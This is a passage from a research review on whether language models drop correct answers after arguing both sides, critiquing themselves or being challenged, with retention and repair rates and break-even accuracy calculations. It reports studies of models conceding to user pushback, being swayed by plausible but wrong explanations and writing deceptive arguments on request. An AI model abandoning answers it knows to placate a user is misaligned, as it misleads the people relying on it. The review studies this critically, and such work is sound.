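| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | 15.9% |

Even the most stable model gave up a right answer in more than one in six challenges, and the least stable nearly always did. Argument length made little difference on average. Ten-sentence arguments flipped the two smaller Qwen models about 10 percentage points more often than one-sentence arguments did. The three most stable models flipped slightly less often on longer arguments, but the differences were not statistically significant.

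In the attributed version, the researchers added a note saying that the model had produced this reasoning itself in an earlier session. With this note, every model flipped more often, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5 4B. A model that argues both sides writes all the arguments, so any extra weight it gives its own work should also help the argument for the right option.

The flip rate varied widely by subject, from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes when averaged over models. Security studies and professional law also had among the highest rates, while eight of the ten most stable subjects were in science, mathematics or computing. A model can check an argument about arithmetic by redoing the calculation, but it has little to check an argument against in a moral dispute. The tests of gender bias and stereotyping that prompted the original conjecture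 probably resemble moral disputes more than arithmetic in this respect.

The experiment did not measure confidence, but hedging in the models' first answers gives a hint of it. The answers they later abandoned contained more hedging than the ones they kept, so the arguments seem to have overturned the less confident answers more easily.

These flip rates probably overstate what an argue-both-sides prompt would do, so the differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves. The argument is one-sided, and the phrase "what is then the correct answer" hints that the answer should change, so the models may have changed some answers to comply with that hint. Nikeghbal and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning modes, although their prompt did allow some thinking. They don't report asking the questions again neutrally, so we don't know how many answers would have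 changed anyway. They also challenged only correct first answers, which leaves out any wrong answers that a good argument would have corrected.

### Whether stronger models write better wrong arguments

Nikeghbal and colleagues also showed each model ten-sentence arguments written by the other six. Arguments by GPT-5.1, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 35B, the three models hardest to flip, flipped the others at least 57% of the time on average. Arguments by Llama 3.1 8B, the easiest to flip, did so 24% of the time.

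Part of that gap comes from the averaging. The average for each model's arguments excludes that model as a target, so Llama 3.1 8B's average omits the easiest target, while the averages for the three stable models each omit a hard one. If every argument were equally persuasive, the published flip rates would still give averages of roughly 40% for Llama and 54% for the other three. The actual gap is more than twice as large, so some of it reflects a real difference in how persuasive the models' arguments are.

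A second measure supports this. For each question, the researchers identified the argument that led the most models to change their answers, and the three most stable models wrote about 62% of these arguments. Within the Qwen family, however, the share fell from 13.9% to 7.9% and then rose to 15.9% as model size increased, so persuasiveness doesn't rise steadily with size.

Larger models are also more willing, or more able, to argue for a wrong answer. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had Qwen models write short arguments for right and wrong answers to MMLU questions. They classified 66.5% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% of the 14-billion-parameter model's. They present this as a result about following instructions, and it is little evidence of whether the arguments would persuade anyone. It does suggest that a small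 model told to argue for every option will sometimes fail to argue for the wrong ones. Refusals could have the same effect. Llama 3.1 8B refused 41.3% of the requests for a wrong argument, and GPT-5.1 refused 0.1%.

A model's own view may also affect how well it argues. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that, in debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, models persuaded the judge more often when they defended the view they already held. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view higher, especially for clarity and relevance. A model's case for an answer it believes may therefore be more persuasive even when its case for the other side is rated higher. An instruction to pick "the strongest argument" doesn't specify whether to judge by persuasiveness or by qualities such as clarity and relevance.

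### Persuasive and true

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge proposed answers to questions about pictures, varying only the explanation that came with each answer. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 29.7% when they saw a plain justification. Models accepted 36–39% of even the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once they saw a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when the explanation was empty filler.

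The same explanations cut the rate at which the models rejected right answers from 23.3% to 12.6%. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's willingness to accept answers from its ability to tell right from wrong. The explanations clearly increased willingness but produced no clear average change in ability, and overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Across 41 persuasion techniques, from threats to dense factual detail, the more rhetorical ones were no better than the others at getting wrong answers accepted.

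This confirms that models favor plausible arguments, but it supports the conjecture less than it seems to. Under an argue-both-sides prompt, every option gets a supporting argument. If each argument raised its option's score by the same amount, the softmax function would return the same probabilities as before, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change its output. The model loses confidence in the right option only if some wrong option's score rises more. That can easily happen by chance on a given question, since a question with five options has four wrong ones, any of which might get an unusually convincing argument.

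### When a model reads a case for each side

The closest experiment to an argue-both-sides prompt in this respect is a debate in which a judge answers the question before and after hearing the arguments. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 two-way questions about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each question in three short turns per side. The judges were mostly weaker models.

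| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall of about six points was close to significant. This result best fits the conjecture, since a fairly capable model initially got most answers right and did worse after both sides were argued. But GPT-5.2 started at nearly the same accuracy and improved, so a model that already gets most answers right does not necessarily get worse.

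Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% when a single advocate argued for one answer, which was right in some sessions and wrong in others. It fell about as much after a debate, so presenting both sides did not obviously protect the model. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found more benefit from presenting both sides. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B, judging claims about Covid and climate, lost substantial accuracy when a lone adviser argued for the wrong side, but their accuracy was steadier when they read a debate.

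Carro and colleagues also had judges discuss the question in groups after the debate. They had told some judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. In groups with a mix of models, these rates were 18.7% and 25.8%. This looks like evidence that copies of one model find the wrong side more persuasive, but the researchers point out that the copies may instead have held the false beliefs they were given more firmly.

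None of these judges wrote the arguments they read, and the debaters may have given them new facts. Still, the debates show that a balanced set of arguments can move a model toward the correct answer or away from it.

### Whether the effect grows with capability

Within the Qwen family, the flip rate fell from 64.3% at 4 billion parameters to 39.3% at 9 billion and 17.5% at 35 billion. Each model faced its own arguments, so these rates already include the effect of any improvement in the arguments, and their decline means that resistance improved faster than persuasion. This is the most direct evidence on the last of the four premises, and it counts against the conjecture.

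This is only one family, and its largest member, Qwen3.5 35B, isn't strictly comparable because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token (about 3 billion, going by its name). Size is a poor guide to flipping across families, too. Llama 3.3 70B flipped nearly twice as often as Qwen3.5 9B.

A strong model can still be swayed more easily by its own arguments than by those of other models. GPT-5.1 changed its answer after 21.3% of its own ten-sentence arguments, but after only 15.5% of those by other models. The difference was larger for Qwen3.5 4B (71.9% against 61.7%), so this weakness doesn't seem specific to strong models.

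Other experiments mostly suggest that capability helps. In the picture questions, a plain justification cut Qwen3-VL's rejection of wrong answers by 39.6 points at 2 billion parameters, 22.9 at 8 billion and 17.8 at 32 billion. The Gemma 3 models showed no steady trend. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, both proprietary, rejected more wrong answers when those came with explanations, although Cai and colleagues found that Luna was misled on a separate set of questions. Among the debate judges, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma was harmed the most. In the Covid and climate study, GPT-4o did better with a stronger adviser than with a weaker one, while both advisers swayed Qwen2.5 7B equally. Sensitivity to the quality of advice helps as long as higher-quality advice is also more likely to be true.

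The conjecture looks more plausible for reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) appended invented reasoning for the wrong one of two options and tested 17 models, including several reasoning models. Robustness, the share of answers left unchanged by the fake reasoning, rose steadily from Qwen2.5 7B to 72B but only a little among the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model was about as accurate as Qwen2.5 32B, but its robustness rate was nearly 15 points lower.

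The reasoning models were worse mainly on datasets of human preferences, where the "right" option is the response people preferred. On factual questions with fake chains of thought, they were more robust than the ordinary models. Wang and colleagues concluded from the written-out thinking of two reasoning models that such models absorb fake reasoning as if it were their own. That would be a serious problem for a model whose own reply is full of arguments for wrong answers. However, the most damaging insertion was a brief endorsement, like "most experts agree", which is closer to advice than to an argument.

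Strong general ability doesn't make a model's opinions immovable either. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), persuasion with relevant facts changed up to 72.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs. But the conjecture holds only if stronger models are easier to move away from answers they know, and the evidence on factual questions mostly shows that they are harder to move.

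### Essays that change the writer's rating

In the experiments so far, models were given arguments to read, even when they had written those arguments earlier. Social psychologists have long studied how writing an argument affects the writer. In induced compliance experiments, people write an essay for a position they don't hold, and their attitude often shifts towards it afterwards, especially if they feel they chose to write it.

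*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether writing an essay about Vladimir Putin would change GPT-4o's ratings of him. In 150 separate runs, the model wrote 50 positive essays, 50 negative ones and 50 about the normal distribution, an unrelated topic. The researchers then announced a new task and asked for ratings of Putin on four seven-point scales, adding "Please do not base your answers on the prior task". On a combined, standardized scale, the average rating was 1.04 after a positive essay, −1.03 after a negative one and about zero after the unrelated one. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025) gives a difference of 1.5 points on the question about overall leadership. The effect sizes are far larger than in human studies, probably in part because repeated runs of one model vary less than people do.

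A second study of 900 runs varied whether GPT-4o was nominally free to choose its essay. The gap between the positive and negative conditions was 2.32 standardized units with the choice and 1.76 without it. Lehr and colleagues took the difference as a sign of something like human cognitive consistency, in which people adjust their attitudes to match what they have chosen to do. They had Claude 3.5 rate the essays and found that quality did not account for the difference. They also acknowledged a more ordinary cause for much of the shift, which is that a model that predicts the next words tends to continue praising when its context contains praise.

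Cummins and colleagues found in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that an essay's slant shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it. This suggests that the model was responding to the prompt's content, not to a conflict with its own past behaviour. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues answered that they had new data invalidating this evidence, and that they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance. The effect may also depend on the set-up. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) simulated attitude-change experiments and found that a stripped-down language-model actor did not change its attitude in any condition.

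Whether opposing essays would cancel out matters more for the argue-both-sides prompt than whether GPT-4o has anything like a self. The two studies didn't test this, because GPT-4o wrote on only one side of the question in each run. A rating of a politician also has no correct answer, so a shift in it isn't the same as giving up a known fact. The results do show that a model's own one-sided writing can shift its later judgement even when the model is told to ignore that writing.

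### An explanation without self-deception

A strong model could lose right answers under this prompt even if its own bad arguments weren't especially persuasive to it. The prompt tells the model to choose "based on the strongest argument". A model that follows this literally will go by its ranking of the arguments and ignore whatever had made it sure of the answer. Its accuracy will then equal the accuracy of its ranking, however much it knew beforehand. The model should instead consider the arguments together with what it already knew.

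Two hypothetical models answer questions with two options. The stronger one is right 95% of the time under a plain prompt and ranks the argument for the right option first 85% of the time. The weaker one is right 55% of the time and ranks that argument first 65% of the time. If each model's ranking errors are unrelated to its plain-prompt errors, the results for 100 questions would be roughly as follows.

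| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the plain prompt | 95 | 55 |
| Right answers lost by following the ranking | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 4 | 29 |
| Right when following the ranking | 85 | 65 |

The stronger model loses 10 points and the weaker one gains 10, even though the weaker model abandons more right answers because it is worse at ranking. The weaker model has a net gain only because it had so many wrong answers to correct. A large model can therefore gain less from the prompt than a small one while being harder to mislead.

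Bayes' rule shows what each model should have done when its ranking disagreed with its first answer. For the stronger model, the odds that the first answer is right are

(0.95 × 0.15) : (0.05 × 0.85), or about 3.4 to 1

so it should stick with that answer, though with less confidence. For the weaker model, the odds are

(0.55 × 0.35) : (0.45 × 0.65), or about 2 to 3

so it should switch. By this rule, the stronger model would keep its 95% and the weaker one would still rise to 65%. Going by the strongest argument is good advice for the weaker model and bad advice for the stronger one.

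Real models are unlikely to follow the instruction so literally. A model's knowledge will usually influence which argument it ranks strongest, and questions that are hard to answer are often hard to argue about. If a model used its ranking on only half the questions, the 10-point changes would shrink to five. Replacement would still count as a forced loss of confidence under the earlier definition, since the average probability of the right answer falls without good reason. But the loss would come from the instruction about how to decide, and the model need not have misled itself.

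Some results fit this account. After the debates, Gemma 3 4B was no more accurate than guessing. It behaved as though it had discarded what it knew and could not tell which side had argued better, although the long transcript may have confused a model that small. In the original study by Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy, Argument Generation raised GPT-4o mini's score from 55.8% to 71.7% on IBM-30K, where the task is to rate the quality of arguments. On CommonSenseQA, where everyday knowledge usually settles the answer, its score fell from 82.5% to 80.3%. A model that relies more on comparing arguments should do better at the first task and may do worse at the second.

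Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) propose in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that criticism helps a judge when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. A judge model had to decide whether another model's solution to a programming or logic problem was correct, with or without a critic's comments. The comments improved its verdicts in three of five pairings, and both conditions held in all three. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, the judge checked far less once a critic had commented, and its score barely changed. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings and the most capable models were in the three successful ones. A model that is both critic and judge can't draw on a better judge's knowledge, but writing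 the arguments may still bring out considerations it would otherwise have missed.

Changing the prompt's wording should affect replacement and self-deception differently. If the prompt had the model weigh its arguments together with everything else it knows, a loss caused by replacement should shrink, but a model that had been persuaded by its own bad argument would still choose the wrong answer.

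## What happens when a model is told to criticise its own answer

Self-critique experiments, unlike argue-both-sides prompts, produce a first answer that can be compared with the revised one. The comparison shows how many right answers the model abandoned and how many wrong ones it corrected. Both counts matter because a less confident model will usually change more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

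### Retention, repair and break-even accuracy

In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a revision with two rates. The retention rate is the share of correct first answers that are still correct after revision, and the repair rate is the share of wrong first answers that become correct. Every answer that is right at the end was either right at first and kept, or wrong at first and repaired. So

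accuracy after = accuracy before × retention + (1 − accuracy before) × repair

The equation is exact for any set of questions on which someone has measured the rates, whatever made the model change its answers.

Revision makes no difference to the score when accuracy after equals accuracy before. Writing A for that accuracy, R for retention and P for repair,

A = A × R + (1 − A) × P

A × (1 − R + P) = P

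A = P / (1 − R + P)

At the break-even accuracy, revision corrects as many answers as it makes wrong. Revision helps a model that starts below this accuracy but hurts one that starts above it, because the model then has too few wrong answers to correct to offset the right ones it makes wrong.

Yang and colleagues measured the rates for Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. Their follow-up simply asked the question again. The model kept 91.7% of its right answers and repaired 44.9% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%:

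0.710 × 0.917 + 0.290 × 0.449 = 0.781

If self-criticism turns 8.3% of a model's right answers wrong and corrects 44.9% of its wrong ones, the break-even starting accuracy is 0.449 / (0.083 + 0.449), or about 84%. At the same rates, a model that started at 95% would fall to about 89%, because in every 100 questions it would lose about eight right answers and correct about two of its five wrong ones.

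Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, expresses the same point as a ratio. At 75% accuracy, a model has three right answers for every wrong one, so to stay as accurate, it must correct wrong answers at three times the rate at which it loses right ones. At 95% accuracy, the rate must be 19 times as high. A model at 95% that loses more than one in 19 of its right answers will therefore become less accurate even if it corrects every error.

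A falling score is poor evidence that a model readily abandons right answers. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers, a higher share than Llama 3 8B, and corrected 23.9% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, because it started above the break-even point of about 88%, where the answers it corrected would have offset the ones it lost.

Starting accuracy doesn't fully explain how a model responds to being asked again. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2.5-72B both started at about 85%. When asked again, Qwen2.5-72B kept 98.4% of its right answers and its accuracy rose by about a point. GPT-4 Turbo kept only 81.7% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell to 77.4%. The second prompt contained no criticism of the model's answers and no instruction to criticise them. Without this neutral re-ask for comparison, researchers testing a critical prompt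 would have attributed the whole drop of nearly eight points to that prompt.

Some right answers are also lost by chance. The model described earlier draws its answers at random, with a probability of 0.80 on the right option, so its retention and repair rates are both 80%. Its break-even accuracy is therefore also 80%.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the equation to repeated revision. If the two rates stay the same from round to round, each round multiplies the distance from the break-even accuracy by R − P. After t rounds,

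accuracy = A\* − (R − P)ᵗ × (A\* − A₀)

where A₀ is the starting accuracy and A\* is the break-even accuracy. A\* is also the formula's fixed point, meaning that a model that reaches it stays there. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, R − P is 0.468, so accuracy would go from 71.0% to 78.1%, 81.5% and 83.0% before levelling off at about 84%. The model that started at 95% would sink towards the same 84%.

Constant rates are a strong assumption. The questions that a model still gets wrong after several rounds are probably the hardest, which should lower the repair rate over time. Still, Yang and colleagues found that the formula closely tracked five rounds of re-asking in their tests of eight models. They also started one process from several different accuracies and saw it converge on the same value. Reitich stresses that the rates belong to a particular prompt, set of questions and scoring rule rather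 than to the model itself, so the 95% model in the example is only an illustration.

### How much the wording matters

In their 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues tried two other follow-ups on Llama 3 8B. The reassuring one began "I think your answer is likely to be correct" and asked for a refined final answer. The doubting one, which they call the critique prompt, read "Are you sure? Please reconsider and answer the question again." The rates below are averages over GSM8K, MMLU and BoolQ (a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages). The accuracies for these two follow-ups come from putting the published rates for each test into the equation above.

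| Follow-up | Retention | Repair | GSM8K accuracy | MMLU accuracy | BoolQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | – | – | 71.0% | 62.2% | 62.3% |
| Question asked again | 90.9% | 29.3% | 78.1% | 64.0% | 64.8% |
| Reassuring | 96.2% | 14.6% | 75.9% | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| Doubting | 67.8% | 48.7% | 69.1% | 54.1% | 57.5% |

When the follow-up expressed doubt instead of simply asking again, the model kept an average of 67.8% of its right answers, down from 90.9%, and corrected an average of 48.7% of its wrong ones, up from 29.3%. It had started with more right answers than wrong ones, and its accuracy fell below its starting level on all three tests.

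The comparison between the critical follow-up and the plain re-ask is the closest direct evidence that critical wording itself makes a model drop correct answers. Both follow-ups used the same model and questions, and neither contained any information about the answer, so the wording is the remaining explanation for the 23-point difference in retention. The plain re-ask also serves as the control that the definition of a forced loss of confidence requires.

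The experiment comes close to measuring confidence. For MMLU and BoolQ, Yang and colleagues gave the model the right option as its earlier answer, then measured the token probability it assigned to that option. Retention on these tests is the average of these probabilities. Compared with simply asking the question again, the doubting follow-up lowered the model's confidence in right answers by 24 points on MMLU and 31 points on BoolQ.

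The BoolQ results also suggest that doubt made the model more willing to switch answers but not noticeably better at finding its errors. When asked again, it switched 29.8% of its wrong answers and 14.0% of its right ones, a gap of about 16 points. When the follow-up expressed doubt, it switched 62.3% of its wrong answers and 45.4% of its right ones, a gap of about 17 points.

However, all of this evidence comes from one small model released in 2024 and one sentence expressing doubt. That sentence doesn't ask the model to look for faults, so it is closer to user pushback than to a true self-critique prompt. It also hints that the user is unhappy, and any loss caused by that hint may not carry over to an argue-both-sides prompt, which doesn't contain one.

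Large models are also sensitive to wording. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 187 yes-or-no questions about what caused an event. One follow-up said only "Please think again carefully". Another made the same request but first explained that the researchers always ask models to double-check. With this explanation, the share of answers that the model changed fell from 17% to 4% for GPT-4o, from 61% to 50% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 87% to 71% for Mistral Large 2.

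These figures include changes to wrong answers, but many of the changed answers had been right. When simply asked to think again, GPT-4o changed 13% of its right answers, GPT-4 Turbo changed 51% and Mistral Large 2 changed 80%. On a second test, about whether arguments were logically valid, Mistral Large 2 changed 98% of its right answers and 99% of its wrong ones, so the request was in effect working as an instruction to give the other answer.

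Such changes of answer are a poor measure of confidence. When Pawitan and Holmes had Mistral Large 2 rate its confidence from 0 to 100 before the routine double-check, it changed 1% of its answers instead of 71%. The model probably kept its answers to stay consistent with the high number it had just written, not because giving a rating had made it that much more confident. Token probabilities did help predict which answers a model would keep, but GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo still often changed answers to which they had given a probability of around 0.9.

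*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of wordings, testing five revision instructions on 11 open-weight models. All five instructions started from the same first answers to BoolQ questions. Every instruction lowered accuracy on average, and the neutral one lowered it least. More forceful instructions to switch corrected more wrong answers but made even more correct answers wrong.

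Zhang also recorded how revision changed the log probability of the correct answer in one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B. It fell on a substantial share of questions. This is one of the few measurements of confidence before and after revision. However, Zhang pools the questions that the model first got right with those it got wrong, so the result does not show how often revision lowers confidence in a correct answer the model has already chosen.

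Worked examples in the prompt, like its wording, shift the balance between retention and repair. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B more examples of keeping a right answer, retention rose and repair fell. Training can improve both retention and repair. After they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a mixture of right answers to keep and wrong answers to fix, revision raised its BoolQ accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%. When they trained it only on wrong answers to fix, it learned to switch almost every time, repairing 98.9% of its errors on BoolQ but keeping just 1.3% of its right answers.

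### Faults that aren't there

The sceptical view of self-correction comes mainly from Huang and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that language models could not yet reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. In one of their tests, GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 GSM8K problems at first and 183 after one round of review.

Reitich used these totals to calculate what share of its right answers GPT-4 kept. GPT-4 had only nine wrong answers to repair. If it repaired none of them, it lost eight right answers, and if it repaired all nine, it lost 17. It therefore kept between 91% and 96% of its right answers. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4 revise only the answers known to be wrong, and its total rose to 195. So it could fix some of its errors once someone else had found them, and much of the difficulty was in telling which answers needed fixing.

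More recent models have the same difficulty. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested five non-reasoning models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on college-level materials science problems. Each model solved a problem, looked for issues in its solution and then revised it. Across the five models, revision turned 342 right answers wrong and 233 wrong answers right, for a net loss of 2.1 percentage points in accuracy.

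In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the main cause was a false criticism, in which the model "corrected" a fault that wasn't there. GPT-3.5's remark about blunted swords in the fencing question is the same kind of error. Rounding and precision came next, at 8.7%. Successful repairs mostly fixed real mistakes in formulas, calculations and concepts. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model most often just repeated what it had said (56.1% of cases).

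The published totals don't include retention and repair rates, but both can be estimated. The five models' accuracy with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting averaged about 67%. If their first answers in these runs were about as accurate, they kept roughly 90% of their right answers and repaired roughly 14% of their wrong ones. That puts the break-even accuracy at about 58%, well below the models' starting accuracy.

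Revision lowered scores by 2.6 points on easy questions, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the model having more right answers to spoil on easy questions and more real errors to fix on hard ones. That fits the equation, although retention may also have differed between the groups. They didn't run a neutral re-ask, so some of the 342 losses might have happened anyway. But false criticisms account for most of the losses, and they are hard to attribute to chance alone.

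Of all the results on self-critique, this one is the most relevant to the argue-both-sides prompt, because that prompt requires the model to argue against the right answer. The argument could be less damaging because it is required. A model told to write an objection to every option has less reason to take any one objection seriously than a model that looked for a fault and apparently found one.

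### Answers that a model can check

Since 2023, several experiments have found that revision can help without outside feedback. The most systematic is reported in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which compares tasks that differ in how easily a model can check its answer. Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is at one extreme. The model receives a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false" and must find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking a proposed set takes only a pass through the list.

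The table compares SAT with the open-ended questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The retention and repair rates come from the shares of right and wrong answers that Stav and colleagues published.

| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT retention | SAT repair | Reasoning accuracy | Reasoning retention | Reasoning repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 94% | 50% | 17% → 26% | 76% | 15% |
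| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 99% | 58% | 38% → 43% | 75% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 100% | 74% | 29% → 32% | 76% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 99% | 68% | 35% → 47% | 93% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% → 100% | 100% | 100% | 81% → 82% | 99% | 9% |

All ten accuracies rose, a much better result than Huang and colleagues found. On SAT, the models lost almost no right answers. On the reasoning questions, three of the five models lost about a quarter of their right answers but still improved overall, because they had started with so many wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions from the same collection, Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost slightly more right answers than they gained.

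Retention on SAT was high even though the follow-up described the model as a "strict, skeptical" verifier. The critique prompt for the open-ended reasoning questions used the same two adjectives. The SAT prompt also had the model check the clauses one by one, and critical wording seems to do very little harm when a model can test a suspected fault like this. The prompt for the reasoning questions had safeguards too. It told the model not to assume that the answer was right or that it was wrong, to report only specific errors, and to write "No errors found" if there were none. A prompt that orders the model to find problems doesn't let it report that there are none, and neither does one that requires an argument against every option.

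Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy each reasoning task's answers are to verify. The easier the answers were to verify, the more the revising models gained on average, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The revising models gained 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and lost 4.3 on film recommendations, where there is little to check an answer against.

However, the gains may overstate the value of criticism. The first prompt for the open-ended reasoning questions told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine", while the later steps invited it to reason. Some of the improvement could have come from the model's first chance to work through the problem. Testing this would require asking the question again with the same room for reasoning but without asking for criticism.

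Low retention also may not mean that a model has lost knowledge if it knew little to begin with. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% right at first and kept fewer than a quarter of those answers. At that accuracy, many of the right answers were probably lucky guesses.

A higher score after self-criticism can also be misleading. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that when small and mid-sized models appear to correct themselves, they may be fixing the answer's format. If a model solves a problem but writes its answer in a form that the grading program can't read, a second attempt can raise the score without any change in reasoning.

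One of Zhang's results may be an example of this. Llama 3.1 8B went from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K after revision, but Yang and colleagues had measured 71.0% for the older Llama 3 8B on its first attempt. Something about Zhang's set-up, such as the format or the space for reasoning, probably held back the first answers. Across the 29 models in Zhang's study, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. The yes-or-no format alone can't explain the poor result on BoolQ, because the causal inference test also asks for a yes or no.

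The effect of self-criticism also depends on whether the model chooses from a list or writes its own answer. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to six models in both formats and had them review their answers up to five times. Multiple-choice answers rarely changed, for better or worse. Free-form answers changed more often, mostly for the better in the first round or two and increasingly for the worse after that.

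The follow-up in that study was neutral, asking the model only to review its previous responses. Llama 3 8B's losses on MMLU show that multiple-choice answers can be far less stable when the prompt expresses doubt. Some of the free-form changes may also reflect the grading, since another model judged those answers and could have scored two wordings of the same answer differently. Still, the result suggests that tests with lettered options, the natural setting for an argue-both-sides prompt, may understate how often a model would change a right answer in ordinary writing.

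### How much the model may write

A model needs a long enough reply to work out whether a criticism is sound. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had small open-weight models answer a multiple-choice question and then challenged them with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee capped their replies at either 96 tokens (a few sentences) or 1,024, then read their final answers from the probabilities of the option letters.

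| Model and test | Reply limit | Retention | Repair | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 91.6% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 86.4% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 87.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 87.4% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 96.4% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 96.4% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

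With short replies, the challenge had little effect on accuracy or lowered it, though only the loss for Qwen3-8B was statistically significant. Accuracy rose with long replies, and all three gains were significant. Many earlier findings that pushback is harmful may therefore be partly due to researchers keeping replies short. Pawitan and Holmes, for example, told their models to be brief.

The improvement came almost entirely from repair. Retention stayed about the same in two of the three comparisons and fell by five points in the third, on MMLU, where Qwen3-4B gave up more right answers when it could write more, even though its score rose. That loss matters more than the higher score when judging whether a prompt makes a model abandon correct answers. At these rates, self-criticism raises MMLU accuracy only for a model that starts below about 76%. Qwen3-4B started at 66%, but a model that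 started at 90% would lose about eight points.

Lee's results share a weakness with those of Stav and colleagues. The models gave their first answer as a single letter, so the long reply to the challenge was their first chance to reason in writing. That chance alone may explain the results. Lee didn't ask the question again in neutral terms with the same reply limit, so the experiment can't show whether the challenge itself had any effect.

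In the 1,024-token runs of Qwen3-4B on MMLU, the model abandoned 12.4% of its right answers when it completed its reply and 38.7% when it hit the token limit. The unfinished replies probably came from harder questions, which would explain part of the gap. But a model that has to answer halfway through its reasoning may also have raised an objection that it hasn't yet dealt with. An argue-both-sides prompt could have the same problem if the limit cuts off the later arguments.

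Even with the longer limit, which gave it room to reason, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had first given a probability of at least 90%. OLMo-2 7B, a model from another family, abandoned 12.8% of such answers. It never changed an answer when it had to respond with a letter straight away, so its losses came entirely from what it wrote after the challenge. About 80% of its long replies opened by conceding to the user.

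## When considering the other side raises confidence or improves calibration

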